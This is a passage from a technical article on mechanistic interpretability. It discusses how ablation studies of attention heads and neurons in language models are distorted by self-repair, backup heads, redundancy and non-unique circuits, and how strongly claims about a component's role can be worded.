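The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum. Suppose a later component limits the logit difference when both heads are strong, so that the last run gives 4.0 instead of 5.0. The indirect effect is then −0.5, and the two effects add up to 1.5 although the total is still 0.5. Mechanistic Validity's *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)* gives the sum as a general rule for a related experiment, in which the researcher changes the prompt and treats the head as the intermediate step. The rule holds only without interactions of this kind, which the page mentions when it discusses longer paths.

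Researchers can compute a head's direct effect without an ablation by projecting its output onto the answer direction, but this leaves out any effect the head has through later heads. A head that passes information to later heads can therefore matter a great deal and have no direct effect. In the IOI circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name work at an earlier token, and their output reaches the answer only through other heads. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern for whole layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

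A total effect of zero can also mean two different things. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a tiny model in which a component passes on a signal and a later component responds to it. With a signal of 2, the cases look like this:

| | Component adds | Later component adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
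| Self-repair, ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0 under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, the signal never reaches the output, so the ablation correctly shows no loss. In self-repair, other components supply the signal after the ablation, so the total effect doesn't show which component normally supplies it.

### How compensation distorts a specificity score

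Later components change the ratio of on-task to off-task effect only if they restore a different fraction of the loss on each task. The hypothetical heads below have backups on only one of the two tasks.

| | Direct effect on IOI | Direct effect on SVA | Offset on IOI | Offset on SVA | Share from direct effects | Share from total effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised head with a backup on IOI | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
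| General head with a backup on SVA | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Ablation makes the general head look more specific than the specialised one. The model can do subject-verb agreement (SVA) without the general head, so the score is right about how much the model depends on that head for SVA but wrong as a description of what the head does.

Conditional effects have the same weakness. The SVA head from earlier sections has an effect of 0.9 on long-distance prompts and 0.0 on adjacent ones. The head may work only across a gap, or it may contribute 0.9 in both groups while another head compensates on adjacent prompts. When the noun is right next to the verb, a head that attends to the previous token could supply the noun's number if the first head stops doing so. Comparing the direct effects in the two groups would help distinguish these explanations.

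### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found compensation while checking their IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They had identified three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they fed these heads a name, it came out among the five strongest tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Removing all three heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 from the normal 3.56, although they had expected it to ruin the model's performance on the task.

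After the removal, other heads began to affect the answer directly. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of them behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two favoured the repeated name. A researcher who ablated the three main heads and looked only at the score would have concluded that they hardly matter for IOI, even though they write most of the answer in the intact model.

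Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still encourage it.

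They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. They replaced the output of one layer with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test, and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. A later attention layer often added more to the right answer, which they call the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Only the attention layer's response resembles a backup taking over, since the MLP blocks were already pushing the answer down and did so less once its logit had dropped.

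Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using ordinary text rather than one task. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the ablation does not remove. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In the three-node example, the self-repair is 1.5.

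Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models, mainly in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. After they ablated a head, later components restored almost none of its contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so ablating a useful head sometimes improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change after ablation. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

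Some of it doesn't even come from later heads or neurons. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later head or neuron responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the change in the right token's logit is

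$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. The 2% rescaling makes up for almost two fifths of the 0.5 that would otherwise be lost. They estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in general.

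This is another reason to use the logit difference, which is usually much smaller than the logit itself, so the rescaling changes it less. With a logit difference of 3.5 instead of a logit of 10, the same rescaling gives a change of −0.44, hiding only 0.06 of the head's contribution of 0.5. The kind of ablation also matters. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits on about 91% under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

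### Ablations as doses of one signal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair follows a single rule. They propose that the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, so the ablation reveals this response rather than causing it. To test this, they varied the strength of the ablation instead of only switching the component on or off.

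They asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's value on a statement and $a(x')$ its value on the partner. The dose $\lambda$ of any replacement value $v$ is its position between these two values:

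$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement. For a hypothetical neuron with a value of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the usual ablations correspond to quite different doses.

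| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over three true statements for each false one, 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation reverses and exaggerates this neuron's signal on the true statement and strengthens the existing signal on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal in either case. The SVA head from the earlier example fits on the same scale. Its balanced mean was a dose of 0 (effect 1.8), its output on a singular prompt was a dose of −1 (effect 3.6), and its mean over plural prompts was a dose of +1 (no effect). Even a balanced mean is neutral only on average. When the two values in a pair are close together, $\Delta$ is small and the dose becomes large. In the experiments, mean ablation gave some pairs a dose as large as 5.1 in absolute value.

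Ahmad and colleagues then measured what a later component $r$ contributes at each dose. They set the core to the dose, swapped $r$'s activation for the value it takes on the partner statement (with the partner's core set to the matching dose), and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. Between −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

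Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

A neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model shows how a counterweight can be mistaken for a backup. Its line has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at −1. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which would count as compensation in an ablation study, even though the neuron still lowers the margin at a dose of 0. It supports the right verdict only beyond a dose of about −1, where the core is pushed past its partner's value.

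This changes how to interpret a small total effect. In the three-node example, head B rose from 0.5 to 2.0 after the ablation. If B had instead risen from −1.5 to 0, the total effect would still be 0.5, but B would have been cancelling most of A's contribution before the ablation. In that case 0.5 is a fair measure of what A achieves in the intact model and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it, so a specificity score based on total effects would need no correction.

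They studied 81 later components, chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Most were neurons, but some were smaller parts of heads and MLP blocks. For 68 of them, the slope was reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at new doses of +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Components with steeper slopes also tended to have input weights that lined up better with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, so the weights alone give some indication of which components will seem to compensate.

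The researchers also returned to IOI in GPT-2 Small, taking two of the three name movers as the core and swapping the names in 300 pairs of sentences. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come after the core, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 of layer 10 was the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Earlier work had identified it as a head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to produce. Two of the backup name movers didn't measurably respond. The tenth head followed a curve, which became a line once the researchers controlled head 7 of layer 10 together with the core.

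If this is right, some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found comes from the method. Resampling gives every prompt a different, unrecorded dose, so even a perfectly regular response will look irregular. This seriously challenges the view that self-repair has no simple explanation, but doesn't yet overturn it. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, where prompts have no natural partner and the dose isn't defined in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues studied one verdict at one token, plus IOI. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited. But they note that swapping a value needn't shrink the residual stream as deleting one does, so the earlier estimate for deletions still stands.

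The straight line is also an approximation. The new doses lay between the old ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

The word "counterweight" can also describe a component that behaves like a backup. One neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone, as one would expect of a backup. It responds gradually rather than switching on only after a failure, but "releasing opposition" still doesn't describe it well. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with no response to the core in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation, and that their results don't rule this out elsewhere.

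### Two heads that can replace each other

Two components interact when the effect of ablating one depends on the state of the other. Compensation is one form of interaction. As the simplest case, suppose the logit difference is 3.0 if at least one of two heads works and 1.0 if neither does. The table compares these redundant heads with a pair in which each head has an effect only if the other works.

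| | Redundant heads | Heads that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both running | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First ablated | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second ablated | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Both ablated | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Joint effect | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ablating the redundant heads one at a time gives two effects of zero, and using more prompts won't change that. Only ablating both together shows that the pair has an effect of 2.0. For the heads that only work together, ablating either one gives an effect of 2.0, so adding the two effects counts the same 2.0 twice.

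Joint ablation also reveals the compensation in the three-node example. Ablating either A or B alone lowers the original value of 3.5 by 0.5, but ablating both lowers it by 2.5, to 1.0. With B already ablated, ablating A therefore causes the full reduction of 2.0.

It is hard to know which heads to combine, because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when checking whether their 26-head circuit, which has about 67 million subsets, was complete. A circuit is complete if removing the same heads from it and from the whole model leaves both with similar scores. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, the model will score higher.

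The gaps were small for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. A search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Even this carefully studied circuit therefore leaves out some interactions, which random joint ablations did not reveal.

They also tested whether the circuit needed each head by looking for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the normal logit difference. This is a sensible way to test a suspected backup, but because the researcher can choose which other heads to remove, a head that matters only in a damaged version of the circuit can also pass.

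### Averaging over many ablations

Instead of choosing one set, a researcher can average a head's effect over many. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines removing all $n$ components in a random order and records how much the output falls when component $i$ goes. Averaged over every possible order, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[Y(N \setminus S) - Y(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\}))\bigr]$$

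where $N$ is the set of all components, $S$ is the set already removed and $Y$ is the output with the listed components running. For the redundant pair, a head's removal costs nothing if it goes first and 2.0 if it goes second, so each head has a value of 1.0. The values always add up to the effect of removing everything, which single ablations don't guarantee.

Two heads that need each other also get 1.0 each, because removing the first has an effect of 2.0 and then removing the second has none. Since the average is the same for these heads as for heads that back each other up, researchers should also report the effect of removing each head alone. The average also takes many runs to compute. Sampling 200 orders of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads requires 28,800 ablated runs for each prompt, and many of those runs use a network that has lost most of its heads and may no longer behave usefully like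 the original.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, stay closer to the intact network. They ablate a random 5% or 10% of all components, record the output on one example, and repeat this many times with new random sets. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of components still running:

$$\hat{Y} = b + \sum_{i \text{ running}} w_i$$

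The weight $w_i$ is the component's estimated contribution to that example. Averaging the weights over an input group would give something close to a conditional effect, but for a network with other parts missing as well.

A plain sum may not describe a network whose components interact, so Shah and colleagues tested the regression on random sets of components that were not used to fit it. In three image classifiers, with 2,306 to 82,944 components, its predictions correlated strongly with the measured outputs. They were better than predictions from ablating components one at a time, for every set size tested. The weights also helped in choosing which components to remove to correct a model's mistakes. The method required 50,000 to 200,000 ablations for each example.

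A sum of component effects can predict random ablations well and still miss redundancy. If every combination of the two redundant heads is equally common, the regression gives each head a weight of 1.0 and predicts 3.5 with both running, 2.5 with one and 1.5 with neither, each off by 0.5. If each head is ablated in only 10% of runs, independently of the other, both are missing in just 1% of runs, and the weights shrink to 0.2. The fraction of components ablated is therefore part of the definition of the effect, just like the replacement value. Adding a term for both heads being absent fixes the problem for a suspected pair, but there are too many possible pairs to add a term for each.

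Causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses training instead of random sampling. It gives every attention head a gate between 0 and 1 and, with the model's weights fixed, trains all the gates together so that the model keeps predicting the text well. It does this twice, once with a slight preference for open gates and once with a slight preference for closed ones. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes with it if its gate closes both times, and is dispensable if its gate follows the preference.

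With the redundant pair, a preference for open gates keeps both heads, and a preference for closed gates removes one of them. Which head is removed depends on where training starts, so a researcher could label the first head helpful and the second dispensable from one fit, and the reverse from another. Repeating the fit from different starting points would reveal this. Gating needs far fewer runs than the regression, but it requires gradients through the model, and a gate's final value isn't an effect in logits that a researcher could use in a specificity score.

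A claim about one head may not require any of these larger searches. The researcher can ablate the head on each task twice, once with later components free to change and once with them held at their normal outputs. If the two results agree on both tasks, compensation is unlikely to be distorting the score. If they differ on either task, the researcher can use half of the prompts to find the later components whose contributions changed most, then ablate the head together with those components on the other half. The same set of components has to be used for the target and control tasks, because choosing a separate set for each would reintroduce the difference between tasks that the test is meant to remove.

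## What a specific effect says about a component's role

Suppose ablating a head hurts performance on task A but not on task B, and the result holds up after checks on noise, baselines and compensation. The ablation shows that A depends on the head more than B does, which could be true for several reasons and doesn't establish that the head computes A.

### What a high score leaves open

Ablating a head might hurt a model's performance on questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" but not on questions about dates. Any of the following would produce that result.

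| What the head might do | Why date questions escape |
|---|---|
| Signal that the model should add, not subtract | They don't need this signal |
| Keep context available, such as the fact that the question is about clock times | They need different context |
| Support the answer by favouring tokens that look like times | Their answers look different |
| Supply an input by reading "2:00" as an hour | They contain no clock times |
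| Add the same constant signal on every clock-time prompt | Later components need it only for clock times |

Zeroing a component can have a large effect on a task even when the component's activation barely varies between inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small Qwen model choose between two capitals labelled A and B. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% or less. The neurons' activations hardly vary between questions, so they can't supply the information about which capital is right.

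In the earlier notation for zero and mean ablation, the output of these components is almost all $\mu$, with almost no $\delta(x)$. A control task with a different answer format might have made them look even more specialised. Replacing a component's output with its output on other prompts from the same task takes little compute and can detect an output that is mostly $\mu$.

### Quirke's transfer tests

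Quirke tested what the heads from his ablation screen contribute. In all three models, a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the combined output of a selected set of five heads, with accuracies between 76% and 93%. The heads' output therefore contains this information, but the model may not use it.

Quirke then ablated heads at every token and restored their normal output at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. For Qwen's leading arithmetic head, restoring the answer tokens repaired all of the damage, while restoring the prompt tokens repaired 2%. He interprets this head as supporting the answer. For Qwen's leading clock-time head, the prompt tokens accounted for 82% of the repair and the answer tokens for 6%. This head acts mostly before the answer starts, so it is a better candidate for selecting the operation.

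If a component's output means "add", moving that output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt should push the model towards answering with the sum. Quirke matched the two prompts on template, candidate answers and answer format, and used four controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Output from a prompt with the same computation as the target but different wording | Any new context has this effect |
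| Output from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The head carries the answer, not the operation |
| The target prompt's own output | The patching code disturbs the model |
| A random change of the same size | Any change this large has this effect |

He counted a transfer as successful only if it beat the controls and changed which answer the model preferred.

Patching in the clock-time head's output from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. A same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats, or about 3.8 times. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the source prompt, not the operation. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition.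 He gives no intervals for the two figures, so the difference between them may be noise, but the results don't suggest an effect specific to addition.

Other heads whose output mattered at the prompt's tokens did no better:

| Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clock times, Qwen | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Digits, Llama | 100% | +0.001 |
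| Comparing numbers, Llama | 104% | −0.02 |
| Dates, Mistral | 102% | +0.001 |

The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five families of computation (all the kinds of prompt studied except factual recall), with each model and each family included at least once. No tested head transferred its computation cleanly.

A test that can never succeed would give the same result, so Quirke ran positive controls. He took a function vector, a direction computed from examples of a task, and added it to Qwen's internal state on prompts that didn't specify the task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. He also trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction with three random seeds. With one seed, the model developed a compact internal state for the operation, and the intervention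 raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The models from the other two seeds formed no strong state of this kind, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

These controls show that the method can supply a missing instruction in a real model and override an existing one in a toy model. The negative results are about overriding an explicit instruction in a real model, and neither control shows that the method would detect a head able to do this.

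Quirke also tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separates addition from subtraction in longer expressions such as $(a + b) \times c$. Intervening on it to switch addition to subtraction, or the reverse, produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way, which gives an upper limit of 10.9% for the true rate. The result was the same for $(a + b) + c$. For $(a + b) \times c$, one of the two switches barely affected the output, so that result is weaker evidence. A similar attempt with Llama failed its validity checks.

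MLP blocks, other residual-stream directions or groups of heads may carry a transferable state that the experiments didn't test. The prompts came from fixed templates, and the head-transfer results lack complete intervals.

The test is also hard to pass, because the target prompt still contains the instruction to subtract and every other component can still respond to it. Their combined effect could outweigh that of a head that does signal "add". Failure is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that one head determines the operation than against the claim that it contributes.

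### Whether varying effects reveal a mechanism

We can draw a similar inference from group effects. A head with an effect of 0.9 on long-distance SVA prompts and 0.0 on adjacent ones seems to carry the noun's number across a gap. Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, studied this kind of reasoning in political science. Of 222 quantitative articles that three leading journals published in 2021, 125 reported effects that varied between groups. In 82% of those, the authors treated the variation as evidence about a mechanism.

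Fu and Slough split an effect into the part that runs through the mechanism of interest, $M$, and the part that runs through everything else:

$$\tau(w) = \tau_M(w) + \tau_{\text{other}}(w)$$

A difference between groups is evidence about $M$ only if $\tau_{\text{other}}$ is the same in both. They call this the exclusion assumption and find that researchers rarely state it. In the SVA example, suppose the proposed mechanism is that the head passes the noun's number to one particular later head. These invented effects violate the assumption:

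| | Through the later head | Through other routes | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Adjacent | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The proposed mechanism works equally well in both groups, and the whole difference between their effects comes from other routes. Political scientists often can't measure the routes separately. In a network, the researcher can ablate the head while holding the later head at its normal output. If the routes simply add up, this leaves effects of 0.4 and −0.5, which shows that the difference doesn't come through the later head.

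Fu and Slough show that even when exclusion holds, varying effects are not reliable evidence about a mechanism if the measured outcome is a non-linear function of whatever the mechanism acts on. Their main example is a vote, which changes only when a voter's preference crosses a threshold. The same problem arises in a network when the measured outcome is a probability. In the example below, the head adds exactly 1.0 to the logit difference in every case, and "is" and "are" are the only possible next tokens.

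| | Logit difference without the head | With the head | Effect on logit difference | Effect on probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 24 points |
| Adjacent | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3 points |

The head seems to specialise in long-distance agreement when its effect is measured by probability, although it does the same thing in both groups. The logit difference is much less likely to create this false impression, though it isn't perfectly linear either.

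When both conditions hold, a difference between groups shows that the mechanism has some effect on at least one prompt, which is a much weaker claim than "this is what the head does". Equal effects show even less, because the mechanism may be inactive, it may work equally in every group, or the researcher may have picked a feature that doesn't influence it. Researchers who only want to predict where an ablation will do the most damage need neither condition, because they aren't making a claim about mechanism.

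*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses groups sensibly. It groups a task's examples by how similarly the model seems to process them and finds a circuit for each group. It then treats the groups as hypotheses and tests whether their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on different examples.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A claim about a head's role usually belongs to a larger account of how several components work together, and more than one account may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret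 each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, so a model trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous. But scale alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

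Méloux and colleagues describe these as toy networks. (*Mechanistic Validity*'s case study credits them with finding alternative IOI circuits, but their paper doesn't report any.) But related evidence comes from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some must produce nearly identical outputs. Li and Subramani found that the search method can affect a circuit more than the task does. When two methods searched for the heads and MLP blocks involved in the same task, the circuits they found had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

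Yavuz tested whether different neurons within a group of 12 could have the same effect. He asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" He then set 12 neurons to the values they take on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the models came to prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the right one (Scar). Random neurons never had this effect. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the answer. So the 12 neurons were enough to cause the switch, but the model usually didn't need all of them.

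The best reply to the non-uniqueness argument is that different circuits need not be different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues' searches returned different circuits for rare and common words, but these were parts of one mechanism. The circuits worked almost equally well on each other's words, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also left the copying computation intact.

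This addresses the concern about 85 different circuits better than the one about 536 interpretations of each. If a single circuit fits several algorithms, showing that it is interchangeable with other circuits doesn't identify the right algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts and controls behaviour well. That seems reasonable for choosing an edit, but not for saying what a head computes. In either case, the head's measured effect in the intact model stays the same, and only the explanation of that effect is in doubt.

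### What specificity is good for

A well-tested high specificity score rules out general damage to the model and, for the control tasks tested, the explanation that the component is a hub. It also gives a testable prediction that the same intervention will affect new prompts of the target kind but not other prompts.

Yavuz's neuron groups passed a test of this kind. He chose each group using one wording of a question. Across subsets of a group, the effects on other wordings had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the effects on the original wording. On the original question, the median intervention removed 152% to 189% of the model's margin, depending on the model, which is enough to switch the answer. On other two-step questions it removed only 9% to 18%. Some of the effect was disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Still,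 the groups were specific enough for a researcher to predict where the edit would work. Yavuz selected them by effect size and measured specificity afterwards, so it remains to be shown that choosing components by a specificity score leads to better edits.

Low specificity is also informative, and often easier to interpret. If ablating a head damages SVA as much as IOI, with narrow intervals and no sign of self-repair, then "the IOI head" is the wrong name for it. We can conclude this without knowing what the head does. Editing the head will also harm other tasks, as editing Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks would.

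The neuron circuits were specific, but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical single example. For heads and blocks, the share was 78% to 89%, depending on the search method. A set of neurons can therefore be specific to a task and still account for very little of how the model handles any one prompt.

### How strongly to word the claim

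Mechanistic Validity grades claims by the evidence behind them. Under its *Verdict Anatomy*, a claim should name the component, the behaviour, the model and task, and the strength of the verdict. In *Verdict Tier 2*, a component that the behaviour depends on is "causally suggestive", and non-overlapping circuits that perform equally well are "underdetermined". *Verdict Tier 3* reserves "mechanistically supported" for components that are necessary, sufficient and specific, with consistent and reliable measurements. A claim loses that grade if ablating the component damages unrelated tasks as much as the target task.

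The order of the grades is reasonable, but the selectivity index in the third tier's example is probably only an illustration. The example gives three IOI heads an index of 14.2 against SVA without citing a measurement, and the site's own case study lists the IOI circuit's specificity as untested. Even a third-tier result doesn't establish what the component computes, so the wording has to stay close to the experiment. For a head tested on IOI, SVA or arithmetic, the claims below seem to be about the strongest that each result supports.

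| Result | Strongest wording | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear effect on IOI, no control task | "Ablating this head lowers the logit difference on these IOI prompts." | Whether it matters for everything |
| Similar effects on IOI and SVA | "The model depends on this head for both tasks." | What the tasks have in common |
| Large effect on IOI, narrow interval around zero on SVA | "Of the two tasks tested, the model depends on this head only for IOI." | What the head contributes, and whether SVA has a backup |
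| High share, but a tiny effect on IOI | "The head has little effect on either task." | Whether other heads compensate |
| Specific effect that disappears when the replacement comes from other IOI prompts | "IOI depends on a nearly constant signal from this head." | What the signal is for |
| Larger effect on long-distance prompts than on adjacent ones | "The head matters more on the long-distance prompts tested." | Whether distance is the reason |
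| Larger effect on the long-distance version of minimal pairs | "Rewriting the prompt this way increases the head's effect." | Which part of the rewriting matters, and by what route |
| Similar effects in all groups, with narrow intervals | "The effects differ by at most this much between the groups tested." | Whether another feature changes the effect |
| Several sets of heads with no overlap work equally well | "This is one of several sets that can produce the behaviour." | Which of them the intact model relies on |
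| Specific effect on arithmetic, and a transfer that beats matched controls and switches the answer | "This head's output can switch the model from subtraction to addition on these prompts." | Whether other components can do the same |
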